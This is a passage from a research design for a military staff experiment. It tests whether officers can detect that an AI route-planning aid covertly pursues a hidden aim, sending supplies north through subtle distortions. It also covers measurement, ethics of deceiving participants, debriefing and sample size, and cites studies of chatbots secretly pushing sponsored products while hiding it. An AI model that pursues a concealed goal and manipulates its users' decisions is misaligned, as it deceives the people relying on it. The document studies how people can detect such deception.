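Smith and colleagues came closest to measuring aim inference by asking an open question about the assistant's goal, but their paper doesn't report how either group answered. The other ratings give some clues about the 250 people who saw no warnings. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the assistant's objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw warnings. On a 7-point scale, they rated the statement that the advice had pushed them toward one conclusion at 4.3, and the statement that the assistant had good intentions at 5.0. Many of them may have felt pushed without seeing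 anything sinister in it. However, an honest assistant might have received the same ratings, and the experiment didn't include one.

The reactions of participants who hadn't seen warnings suggest that many hadn't worked out the objective. After they learned it, their rating of how much they had been pushed rose from 4.3 to 5.3, and they more often commented that the objective was news to them. Participants who had seen warnings raised their rating only from 5.6 to 5.9, and more often wrote that the objective confirmed what they had suspected.

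Even the warned participants challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, while they disputed its advice in 28.4%. Those who challenged its motives more often weren't reliably less likely to move toward its objective. An officer who suspects the aid might likewise dispute only the bridge limit, so the researchers can't rely on overheard arguments to learn who has become suspicious.

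### Asking officers what the aid was trying to achieve

After session 12, each officer answers an open question about what the aid was trying to achieve with its recommendations. The question doesn't presuppose a hidden aim, because an officer with the honest aid can answer "to find the fastest route". Two raters then code every answer.

| Answer | Does the officer claim the aid has an aim of its own? | Outcome the aid favours, according to the officer |
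|---|---|---|
| "It looks for the fastest route but gets some wrong." | No | None |
| "It's always too pessimistic about the southern road. The map must be old." | No | North |
| "I don't trust it. Something's going on." | Unclear | None |
| "It changes whichever figure gets us onto the northern route, and we arrive late." | Yes | North |

Only the last officer has inferred the hidden aim. The raters can also give partial credit by counting how many of the red team's three details each answer includes: that the aid favours one route, that this is the northern route and that convoys lose time because of it. The second answer would earn two of the three. The raters must score these details separately from the column about an aim, because a perceptive officer with the biased aid could get all three right.

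The raters work alone, see the answers in different random orders, and don't know which aid the officer used. Poonsiriwong and colleagues followed this procedure to check that their chatbot had used the tactics in its script. The brigade's raters don't need to know the true aim. They can record the outcome each officer names, and the person who holds the key can then compare it with the true aim. Some answers will still reveal which aid the officer used, such as one that mentions a missing road.

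Raw agreement between the raters can be misleading when most answers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Forty staffs of five officers produce 200 answers. Suppose two raters each find a claimed aim in 20% of them. They would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the answers. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.75. The two raters in the chatbot study agreed 90.7% of the time on whether a reply contained a tactic, with a kappa of 0.78.

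Similar agreement seems achievable for the brigade. Smith and colleagues agreed only moderately when identifying their assistant's tactics from its text, but three of them agreed well when sorting users' messages into 16 types of response (an alpha of 0.82, on a scale similar to kappa's). What people say about an adviser may therefore be easier to classify than the adviser's manipulation.

After each officer has answered alone, the staff discuss the question and write a joint answer, which should be the study's main result. Counting a staff as successful if any officer named the aim would produce too many false accusations. If each officer had a 10% chance of wrongly accusing the aid, independently of the others, at least one officer would do so in 41% of five-person staffs.

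### Spreading probabilities over possible aims

The open question misses officers who leaned towards the right answer but didn't want to commit themselves, so each officer then divides 100% among several explanations of the aid's behaviour. The researchers score the answer with the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. They subtract 1 from the officer's probability for each true explanation and 0 for each false one, then square the results and add them up. This table shows the score for an officer who had the skewed aid.

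| Explanation | Officer's probability | Truth | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aim, and no steady lean | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| No aim, but a defect that favours one route | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| An aim of sending supplies north | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 |
| An aim of sending supplies south | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An aim of making convoys late | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Some other aim | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
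| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3550 |

A perfect answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong explanation scores 2. Spreading the probability equally over all six explanations would score 0.83, so this officer did much better than guessing. If the officer had used the biased aid, the same answer would have scored 0.755, because the defect would have been the true explanation. The rule therefore gives no advantage to officers who suspect every aid.

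The scoring rule also rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an officer has narrowed the choice to two explanations and is 60% sure of one, reporting 60% and 40% gives an expected score of 0.48. Claiming to be certain of the likelier one gives 0.80, which is worse. Officers should see an example like this beforehand, on a different subject, so that they understand why overstating their confidence worsens their expected score.

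Besides the score, the researchers should report the total probability the officer assigned to explanations that involve an aim, which is 60% here. This total shows how strongly the officer suspects that an aim lies behind the aid's skew, whether or not the officer identified the right one.

The list mentions the northern aim, so officers should see it only after they have handed in their answers to the open question. If few officers name the aim unaided but many give it most of their probability after seeing the list, this suggests that many could recognise the aim once it was suggested but hadn't thought of it themselves.

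### Forecasting the aid's next recommendation

An officer who understands the aid should be able to predict what it will recommend. These predictions are most useful after the start of session 9, when every staff enters the patrol's corrected southern travel times. Until then, the biased and skewed aids recommend the same routes, so a correct prediction can't show whether the officer thinks the aid has a defect or a hidden aim.

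Suppose the southern route is five minutes faster for a convoy in session 10. An officer who thinks the old travel times caused the errors should now expect the aid to recommend south. An officer who thinks the aid aims to send supplies north should expect it to find another way to do so. The first officer is right about the biased aid, and the second is right about the skewed aid.

The skewed aid distorts about six of the 32 choices in the last four sessions. Before seeing the aid's advice, officers could study the source data for these six and six others, three convoys per session, and forecast each recommendation. The six others keep the close southern choices from standing out. An officer who guessed would forecast all six distorted choices correctly only once in 64 attempts, but would get at least five right about 11% of the time. Six forecasts are therefore too few to classify each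 officer, but the researchers can compare average accuracy between arms.

A correct forecast doesn't prove that an officer suspects intent, because an officer who has only noticed that the aid usually recommends north would give the same answer. Asking which figure the aid will get wrong is a stricter test. An officer who expects the southern threat estimate to rise now that the travel times are correct has understood that the aid will distort a different figure to reach the same recommendation.

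Forecasting may also make officers harder to steer, because they study the data before seeing the advice. This is a reason to leave forecasts out of the first eight sessions, when the researchers want to see how staffs normally use the aid.

### Logs of checking and reporting

The software can log which source data officers open, how long they spend on them, which recommendations they overrule and what they write in fault reports, all without anyone questioning them. Every arm of the experiment needs the same fault-report button, with a box for the officer's reason.

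One useful measure is the share of recommendations an officer checks for each route. An officer who opens the source data for 12 of 20 northern recommendations (60%) and 3 of 10 southern ones (30%) seems warier of advice to go north. If the officer had checked 50% of both, that would show diligence but not that the officer had noticed which way the aid was skewed.

Reports on distorted outputs count towards the hit rate, and reports on sound ones towards the false alarm rate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues published a flagging rate only for the replies in which the script called for a tactic, so readers can't tell how often people flagged innocent replies. Their results also suggest that people who report nothing may still have noticed the tactic, because the participants who resisted best hardly used the flags.

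The researchers need to decide in advance what counts as the last of the six outcomes, acting on the conclusion. They could require a staff to stop relying on the aid or report it to the commander, and to give the northern aim as its reason. A staff that withdraws the aid because the screen is slow would not meet this rule. The handover notes that logistics officers write before session 11 can also provide evidence for this outcome, because officers write them for a colleague rather than for the researchers.

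### A closing interview

Written answers are often short, but an interviewer can ask officers what they meant. Smith and colleagues wrote an interview script for 12 people who tried an early version of their warnings. The interviewer first asked what the assistant had been trying to achieve, then went back through the conversation, stopping at particular messages. At one stop, the interviewer asked whether a message sent before the first warning now read differently.

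For the brigade, the interview should begin further from the subject and approach it slowly:

1. How did the campaign go?
2. How did you use the aid?
3. Did anything about its advice surprise you?
4. Did its mistakes have anything in common?
5. What do you think caused them?
6. Could the aid have been working towards something other than the mission? If so, what?
7. When did you first think so, and what did you do about it?

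Interviewers note the question at which each idea first comes up. An officer who says at question 3 that the aid kept pushing convoys north for its own reasons has named the aim with little prompting. An officer who says so only at question 6 has had the idea suggested, so that answer shouldn't count as inferring the aim. Interviewers mustn't know which aid the officer had, and they should use the same wording with everyone. They see each officer alone, before anyone reveals the study's purpose.

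Answers to Question 7 are prone to hindsight bias. Once an interviewer has raised the possibility of a hidden aim, an officer may sincerely but wrongly remember having suspected it for weeks. The researchers can check this recollection against the logs and anything the officer wrote at the time, and should date the suspicion from the earliest written evidence.

The interview comes last because its later questions would contaminate every other instrument. The logistics officers who leave before session 11 are an exception. They answer the final questions and do the interview when they leave, then stay away from their old staff until the campaign ends.

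### How asking about intent can create suspicion

Asking people whether a travel-time estimate is honest may lead them to consider its honesty for the first time. Before Smith and colleagues asked participants an open question about the assistant's goal, they had them rate its intentions, its sincerity and whether its advice had pushed them. Even participants who saw no warnings had therefore met the idea of a hidden motive by the time they described the goal. Asking the open question first would have avoided this.

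Questions that officers expect are less likely to alarm them. The staffs could complete a routine weekly form assessing the radios and the map display as well as the aid. For each item, officers would report on speed, clarity and faults, and on what the next user should know. The form can also include the short suspicion scale, with an item such as "Could this equipment be working against us, for any reason?" Officers who worry about jamming and hacking would find that a reasonable question about a radio. For the aid alone, officers might also be asked what seems to matter most in its route rankings. An officer with the honest aid would probably write "travel time", while one who has noticed the skew might write "getting us north".

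Late questions do less damage because they can't affect decisions that officers have already made. For this reason, Poonsiriwong and colleagues waited until people had finished both tasks before measuring their trust in AI. In the brigade, everything that names a possible aim comes after session 12. But officers may have forgotten earlier doubts by then, so the late questions can't replace the weekly form.

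To find out whether the form itself changes behaviour, the researchers need staffs that don't fill it in during the campaign. They could randomly pick five staffs from each arm, 20 in all, and ask them nothing about the aid until the campaign is over. These staffs would also skip the forecasts, but the software would still log what they do. If the staffs that fill in the form check source data on 40% of choices and the others on 25%, the form has probably made officers more vigilant. In that case, the results from the staffs without the form are a better guide to how a normal headquarters would behave.

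Five staffs per arm are too few to show whether the form helps officers find the hidden aim. The form might make officers warier whichever aid they have, so the comparison of how much they check can use all 20 staffs with the form and all 20 without it. Within each half of the study, every staff gets the same questions in the same order.

### Counting false accusations

An officer who believes that all software has a hidden agenda would correctly accuse the skewed aid of having one, without learning anything from its behaviour. The researchers therefore have to count how often other officers make the same accusation against the honest, faulty and biased aids. This table shows how to score that accusation in each arm.

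| Officer's conclusion | Honest aid | Faulty aid | Biased aid | Skewed aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aim, and no steady lean | Correct | Correct | Misses the lean | Misses the lean and the aim |
| A defect that favours the north | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Correct | Finds the lean, misses the aim |
| An aim of sending supplies north | False accusation | False accusation | False accusation | Aim inference |
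| A different aim | False accusation | False accusation | False accusation | Right to accuse, wrong about the aim |

False accusations have different causes in different arms. An officer who accuses the honest aid has seen no planted errors, so the most likely causes are a general distrust of AI, a rumour or the researchers' questions. If officers on several staffs do this, the weekly form may need rewriting.

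With the faulty aid, officers may see a purpose in coincidences. The staffs whose aid changes in session 7 see about ten errors, and in roughly one such staff in nine, eight or more of them will fall on the same side by chance. Officers who infer a purpose from this are wrong about the cause, although the lean is real. An officer who is convinced that the aid favours one of the two routes, but has no idea which, has an even chance of picking the north, so some will name the northern route by luck, as will some officers in the skewed arm.

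Accusations against the biased aid matter most, because its errors also favour the north. If six of the ten staffs with the skewed aid say it is deliberately sending supplies north, but five of the ten with the biased aid say the same of theirs, there is little evidence that officers can tell the biased aid's defect from the skewed aid's hidden aim.

The staggered starts provide another check, because every staff gets honest advice until its aid changes in session 3, 5 or 7. An accusation before then is false, and the researchers should record it as false when it is made, even if the aid later becomes skewed. If the officer repeats it after session 12, the researchers should look for evidence from after the change before crediting the officer with inferring the aim.

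Of the three civilian experiments, only the one by Sabour and colleagues allows an estimate of false accusations. None of the 40 people with a neutral financial assistant mentioned an ulterior motive, and only one of the 39 with a neutral emotional assistant did. These rates are low, but nobody had asked those participants about motives. Officers asked directly about the aid's purpose may accuse honest aids more often, and the brigade's honest arm would measure how often they do.

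## Recruiting officers, obtaining consent and debriefing them

The brigade study has 40 staffs of five officers each, so it needs 200 participants, plus 40 reserves to replace the logistics officers in session 11. If sessions last three hours, the campaign takes 7,200 hours of officers' time. Few armies would release that many experienced staff officers, so researchers will be tempted to use people who are easier to recruit.

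### Who should take part

| Participants | Availability | Relevance | What their results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | High, with hundreds at one academy on the same timetable | Limited, because they have never worked on a staff | Whether the material works, and what habits future officers start with |
| Junior officers | Moderate, mostly while they attend courses | Moderate, because few have planned for a brigade | How the less experienced members of a staff respond |
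| Experienced staff officers | Low | High | How a real headquarters would probably respond |
| Retired officers | Moderate, with more flexible hours | High for planning, lower for current software | Whether experience helps, but not how today's staffs use their aids |
| Civilians | High | Low | Whether people in general can find the aim |

If cadets find the hidden aim, finding it evidently doesn't take years of staff experience. Researchers can infer little about experienced officers if cadets miss it, because those officers might spot an odd threat estimate sooner or might have learned to accept whatever the planning software gives them.

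Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a National Intelligence University monograph, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI explained its recommendations more fully, but engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Participants said they relied more on the better-explained advice, although their decisions showed no such increase. The brigade's researchers should therefore trust the software's logs over officers' accounts of how much they used the aid. They should also spread experience evenly across the four arms, because an arm with many veterans who are reluctant to use the aid could look unusually vigilant. Hood held the fellowship behind this research in 2020–21, before chatbots were common, so professionals may be less grudging now.

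Hood also found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted significantly more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time, a result that matters more for cadets and civilians. The skewed aid changes its presentation from session to session, sometimes through the map and sometimes through the timing of a report. Inexperienced staffs might follow it more for that reason alone, so the other aids' screens should vary just as much.

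In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 physicians and other advanced clinicians each worked through 12 simulated emergencies online. In six of them, a simulated AI gave recommendations that were right 75% of the time and deliberately wrong otherwise. The researchers told participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often. A clinician might object afterwards that a quarter is more than "occasionally". The brigade's wording, "not perfectly reliable", avoids this objection.

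Serving officers are worth the effort of recruiting for the main study, even if that means running fewer staffs. A real brigade staff mixes ranks, so each of the 40 staffs could have two experienced officers and three junior ones, which cuts the number of experienced officers needed from 200 to 80. Retired officers can do the blind audit and judge whether the distortions look plausible. Civilians can test the software and the wording of the questions.

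### Keeping superiors out of recruitment

The main US rules are in Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 3216.02. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarises the current version, which took effect on 25 July 2025. The instruction applies even when a university funds the study itself, because giving researchers access to personnel for recruitment counts as military support. Duke University Health System's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) also applies the rules to any study that deliberately includes DoD personnel. The rules cover the department's civilian employees and contractors too, so a retired officer who now works for a contractor may need the same protection as a serving one.

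Superiors may not influence subordinates to take part, and they must stay away from the sessions where researchers recruit those subordinates and obtain their consent. This is awkward for an experiment on staffs, since a staff consists of a commander and their subordinates. If four members of a five-officer staff sign up, the fifth knows that refusing could keep the others from taking part.

The researchers can reduce this pressure by approaching officers individually, in several units, and drawing lots among those who volunteer. If 300 volunteer for 240 places, nobody can tell whether an absent officer refused or lost the draw. The staffs will then consist partly of strangers, who may be slower to compare estimates than colleagues would be. Reluctant participants would be a worse problem in the main study, however, because boredom and resentment can both look like distrust of the aid. Existing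 staffs could take part in a follow-up.

Some superiors still have to know what the skewed aid does. The lead researcher needs approval from the command, and whoever gives it should be briefed and then not serve on the staffs taking part in the experiment. The unit's security office needs the same briefing, because an officer who becomes convinced that army software is working against the brigade may report it as a real incident.

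Researchers can pay service members for taking part off duty but not on duty. If the study involves more than minimal risk and recruits in groups, the ethics board has to appoint an ombudsperson from outside the research team. The ombudsperson attends recruitment and checks that volunteers hear that participation is voluntary. The brigade should have an ombudsperson even if the board rates the risk as minimal.

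Cadets need particular care because their instructors also grade them. West Point's rules, *Human Research Protections Program (HRPP)* (version dated December 2025), have a chapter on cadets as research subjects that covers extra credit and coercion. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, recruited through a compulsory course that offered a little credit. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) requires an equitable alternative for students who would rather not take part.

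### What American researchers may conceal

Researchers can't put a skewed aid into a routine exercise and ask permission afterwards, because section 980 of title 10 of the United States Code bars the use of DoD funds for experiments on people who haven't given informed consent in advance. Since an amendment in December 2023, the Secretary of Defense has been able to delegate the power to waive this requirement, but only for work on medical products that may benefit the participant.

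Consent in advance doesn't have to mean full disclosure. Michigan State University explains that in minimal-risk research an ethics board may alter other parts of the consent process, as long as participants know that taking part is voluntary and what the risks are. The detailed conditions are in part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), which normally requires researchers to explain a study's purpose. A board may approve a form that leaves some of this out if:

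- the study poses no more than minimal risk
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it otherwise
- they couldn't practicably use anonymous data in place of any identifiable data they collect
- the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants get the missing information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate

The brigade study can probably meet these conditions, but researchers will have to argue that it meets the first. They can't call the study low-risk by comparing it with the dangers of soldiering, because the definition of minimal risk excludes the hazards of a participant's job. The most serious risk is to an officer's career, if a superior learns that the officer followed a skewed aid for weeks.

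Another clause, which no board may waive, raises a harder objection. It requires researchers to give volunteers the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Many reasonable officers would want to know, at least out of curiosity, that the software might be working against the staff. The best answer is that the consent form discloses everything that affects the officer's risks and workload, and states that some information is being withheld. A board could reasonably disagree, so researchers should raise the objection in their application.

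The regulations also exempt some harmless behavioural experiments from most requirements if participants agree beforehand to be misled. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, describes this exemption as covering research where ethics review would probably add little protection. But the experiment has to be brief, so one with 12 weekly sessions is unlikely to qualify.

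A headquarters could avoid these rules by testing its own staff purely to assess a military programme and giving the results only to the officials in charge of it, but then nobody else would learn from the study.

Psychologists also have to follow the American Psychological Association's code, which allows deception only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe distress. They have to explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The American Psychological Association (2024) has since drafted a revised code, so researchers should ask which version their board applies.

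The application should call the false threat estimate deception, even though the brigade's form contains no false statement, because the aid will display the estimate to people who have every reason to believe it. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* treats both incomplete disclosure and deception as altering consent, so describing the form as merely incomplete would not change that.

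### The medics' trial and the British procedure

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in which they concealed the nature of an adviser from military personnel. The participants included 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, a website about British airborne forces.

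Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a trial in which researchers first measured how each participant set priorities in mass-casualty scenarios with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

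Dstl calls the medic with conflicting priorities "misaligned", but only in the sense that it disagreed with the participant, not that it had a hidden aim. The March 2026 account gives no results and doesn't describe the consent form or the debriefing, so it is mainly useful as a precedent for the design. The concealment was also milder than the brigade's, whose officers may react worse when they learn that software they trusted had been sending convoys the wrong way for weeks.

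The brigade's researchers could still use the first step by having every officer choose routes for a dozen convoys without an aid before session 1. They would then know which officers already preferred the southern road.

In Britain, such a study goes to the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC). The ministry's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2022) makes the committee independent so that the ministry doesn't judge its own research. *Defence research involving human participants (JSP 536)* lists the directive's January 2024 version and guidance from December 2022. *JSP 536 Part 2* (2022) includes a Volunteer Advocate among its roles, which sounds similar to the American ombudsperson.

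According to the Ministry of Defence's *Applying for approval for MOD research involving humans* (updated July 2026), the research sponsor can allow a study to start once MODREC has given a favourable opinion. The researchers have a year from the end of the study to send a summary of their final report, including any feedback to participants. The American route involves more offices, as the DoD typically approves surveys of its personnel separately, after the ethics board has approved them. The brigade's weekly form could well count as such a survey.

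### A consent form that conceals the aid

The American version of the form could read:

> This study, funded by the Department of Defense, looks at how brigade staffs plan supply operations with software. It involves up to 12 weekly sessions of about three hours, short forms and an interview. The reports, estimates and advice you receive may contain mistakes. We can't describe every purpose or feature of the study now, because knowing them could change how you work. We may leave you unaware of parts of the study, or mislead you about them, until all the staffs have finished. We will then explain everything, and you may ask us to delete your own answers. The sessions will take you away from other duties, and a data breach could reveal how you performed. We won't give your results to anyone who commands you or writes your reports. Representatives of the Department may inspect the research records.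 You can refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

The first paragraph mentions reports and estimates as well as advice, so it doesn't single out the software. The sentence about inspection weakens the promise of confidentiality, but the DoD requires it. Storing results under code numbers would help protect confidentiality, although an officer described as "the logistics officer on staff 14" isn't hard to identify.

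The word "mislead" in the consent form may make some officers suspicious. Leaving it out would give a cleaner measure of unprompted suspicion, but officers would then be agreeing to less than the researchers intend to do, so it is better to keep the word and measure its effect. After signing, pilot volunteers could write down what they think the researchers are holding back. If a third of them say the software has an agenda, the form is acting as a warning and needs rewording. In the main study every staff signs the same form, so it can't explain differences between arms, though it could raise the number of accusations in all of them.

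The eCFR's *Documentation of informed consent*, current to 10 June 2026, requires a signed form and a copy for the participant. The board can waive the signature for some minimal-risk studies, but officers who have agreed to be misled should have that agreement in writing.

### Debriefing

If all 40 staffs take part during the same 12 weeks, the researchers can debrief everyone within days of the last interview. If the staffs run in two waves, the first wave has to wait until the second finishes, because one officer who talked about the debriefing could spoil the study. Anyone who leaves early also has to wait, and the researchers should give them a debriefing date on the day they leave.

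Each officer first meets a researcher alone, because nobody should learn in front of a commander that they missed something for ten weeks. The meeting has five steps:

1. The researcher names the aid the staff used and, if it was skewed, its aim. Officers who had an honest aid learn that other staffs didn't.
2. They go through several recommendations together, with the honest version beside the distorted one.
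3. The researcher explains why the distortions were hard to see, and that the red team had removed the obvious ones.
4. The officer explains in their own words what the aid was doing, who wrote the distortions, and whether the study used any software from their own headquarters. If an answer is wrong, the researcher explains again.
5. The officer decides whether to withdraw their data and learns whom to contact with complaints or worries.

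The staff can then talk it over as a group. The ethics board needs to approve a withdrawal rule in advance, because one officer's answers are easy to delete but that officer's part in 96 joint decisions is hard to remove. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* also makes the lead researcher responsible for watching for distress and responding to it.

An officer may understand all this and still stop trusting good software, much as some Tularosa participants kept looking for deception that was no longer there. Researchers could test for this by having officers work through 50 problems with known answers, using a training copy of an aid that their headquarters uses. The officers would do this before session 1, just before the debriefing and a month after it, with different problems each time.

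Suppose officers who used the skewed aid at first reject 10% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, and a month after the debriefing they reject 30% and 80%. They catch more errors, but their sensitivity (*d′*) has fallen from about 1.53 to 1.37, so they have become warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad. If officers from the honest arm change just as much, the likely cause is learning that aids can be skewed, and the researchers should rewrite the debriefing. If only those from the skewed arm change, using the skewed aid has itself affected them, and they should practice with the real aid and be shown the right answers.

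### Whether to publish the distortions

Other researchers need to see the distortions to judge whether they were fair and to repeat the study. But the full set is also a collection of tested ways to steer a staff. Publishing it would also make the scenario useless for later studies, since future participants might read it and language models might learn it from the web.

The distortions themselves are probably less dangerous than they look. They concern a fictional bridge, and anyone planning to mislead a headquarters already knows about leaving out a report. But such a person doesn't have a list of which distortions experienced officers caught and which they missed. That list is the study's most sensitive result, although people who train staffs or test aids also need it.

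The researchers should therefore publish the scoring rule, *w*, the cap, the audit results, the overall detection rates and one worked example of each form of distortion along with the findings. An archive can hold the full script and the detection rate for each distortion, and release them to researchers and defence organisations that explain why they want them. Those readers can check the script against the hash from before the study. Once nobody plans to use the scenario again, the researchers can publish the full script, but the detection rates for individual distortions should stay in the archive.

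## Sample size, analysis and reading the results

The brigade study's 40 staffs are too few for its most important comparison. With ten staffs per arm, the researchers would have about a 50% chance of detecting a large difference in how often officers name the hidden aim. Doubling the study to 80 staffs would raise it to about 80%.

### The main comparison

The main comparison is between the share of officers with the skewed aid who name the northern aim and the share of officers with the biased aid who wrongly name that aim.

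The researchers then compare the skewed arm with the faulty arm in the same way. If they register this order beforehand and test the second difference only when the first is significant, they can use the 5% level for both without increasing the overall risk of a false positive.

### How many staffs the comparison needs

Suppose that 50% of officers with the skewed aid name the northern aim, compared with 20% of those with the biased aid. The number of independent answers needed in each arm is

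*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *p̄* is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting the difference if it is real) at 80%. The numerator is about 3.46 and the denominator is 0.09, so *n* is just over 38, which rounds up to 39 officers per arm.

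Other methods give similar sample sizes. A slightly simpler formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 36. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small groups, requires about 45.

But officers on the same staff don't give independent answers, because they see the same screens and talk to each other for 12 weeks. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

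design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of officers per staff and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. For the brigade, *m* is 4, because each staff's logistics officer leaves before the end. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. Each arm then needs 39 × 1.9 ≈ 74 officers, which means 19 staffs (76 officers).

The 0.3 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

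| Correlation within a staff | Design effect | Staffs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 39 |

In the last row, all four officers always agree, so each staff contributes only one answer. Each staff also gives only one joint answer, so using that as the main result would take 39 staffs per arm, or 156 in all. The joint answer is the best measure of what a headquarters would conclude, but an army that can't provide that many staffs should use the officers' individual answers as the main result and report the joint answers as a secondary one.

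Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise a further correction when a trial has fewer than about 40 groups, because the usual formulas then underestimate how many groups are needed. For the brigade, this correction raises the number of staffs per arm from 19 to 20. The four arms therefore need 80 staffs, with 400 officers and 80 reserves.

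Hemming and Taljaard also point out that adding groups increases power more than enlarging them. The 76 officers in one arm provide about as much information as 40 independent officers. Adding a fifth officer to each of the 19 staffs would raise this to 43, while adding five new staffs of four, which takes about as many extra officers, would raise it to 51.

If only 40 staffs are available, the researchers could put 20 in the skewed arm and 20 in the biased arm. They would lose the other two arms, but could still count false accusations against an honest aid in the sessions before each staff's aid changes.

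### Whether a 30-point difference is realistic

The required sample grows quickly as the difference shrinks. In the earlier invented example, 45% of staffs with the skewed aid and 30% of those with the biased aid reported a deliberate push north. Detecting that difference in officers' answers would take 163 independent officers or 78 staffs per arm, so a four-arm study would need 312 staffs.

No experiment has measured these rates in officers, but a large study of shoppers suggests that 50% may be optimistic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. One in five books was secretly sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61% of people chose one, but only 22% reported noticing any bias. When it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 41% chose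 a sponsored book and 15% reported noticing a bias.

Participants who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured, so the main obstacle was noticing. But the median participant spent about 11 minutes on the study, and officers would have 12 weeks. If 20% of officers named the aim in the skewed arm and 5% in the biased arm, each arm would need 36 staffs.

The researchers should base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change what an army does, because a study planned around a hoped-for difference will probably miss a smaller one that matters. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper limits, since journals tend to publish the larger ones.

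### Recruiting at this scale

Salvi and colleagues recruited the 803 people in their second experiment through an online platform within three days. Finding hundreds of experts is much harder, but possible. For the wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and organised them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew and China's response.

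In an earlier version of the study, with 107 experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues saw a "tendency of an effect" from the weapon's accuracy but had too little data to settle the question. With 48 teams, they reported no effect. Even a sample of that size can reveal only large differences in what whole teams do. With 24 teams in each treatment group, if 20% of teams in one group made a choice, about 59% in the other would have to make it for the study to have 80% power to detect the difference.

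The wargame also required much less of each person, because it had only two moves. The brigade experiment needs nearly twice as many participants, for 12 sessions each. The researchers will probably have to work with several staff colleges or armies and divide each location's staffs evenly among the four arms. They should also recruit all the officers before assigning aids, so that nobody's knowledge of the arms can influence who joins.

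### What rare skewed aids cost

A low base rate of skewed aids means the study needs more staffs, because most of them end up in the comparison groups. This table keeps the 50% and 20% rates, four officers per staff and a correlation of 0.3, and leaves out the small-sample correction.

| Design | Staffs with a skewed aid | Staffs in each other arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, 50% skewed | 19 | 19 | 38 |
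| Two arms, 10% skewed | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Four arms, 25% skewed | 19 | 19 | 76 |
| Four arms, 10% skewed | 12 | 36 | 120 |

With nine skewed aids, one or two unusual staffs could also decide the result.

Unequal groups can help when the skewed arm is the largest, because it appears in both planned comparisons. Assigning 29 of 80 staffs to the skewed aid and 17 to each of the other arms gives about the same precision as 91 staffs in equal groups. The base rate of skewed aids rises to 36%, which shouldn't matter in the main study because officers see only their own aid.

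Giving each staff several aids in turn would further reduce the number of staffs needed. But an officer who has caught one skewed aid will look for another, and Hemming and Taljaard warn against such crossover designs if one treatment can affect the next.

### Stopping early with Bayesian methods

A Bayesian analysis lets the researchers check the results partway through and stop if they are clear. It uses the Bayes factor, the probability of the data if the two rates differ divided by the probability of the data if they are the same. A Bayes factor of 6 turns even odds into an 86% probability that the rates differ, as Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019) explain in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*.

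The researchers could run 40 staffs first and stop if the Bayes factor rises above 10 or falls below 1/10. Otherwise, they run 40 more. Suppose they compare joint answers and assume beforehand that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If seven of ten staffs name the aim in the skewed arm and one of ten in the biased arm, the Bayes factor is 18 and they can stop. If the counts are six and five, the Bayes factor is 0.55, which is almost no evidence either way.

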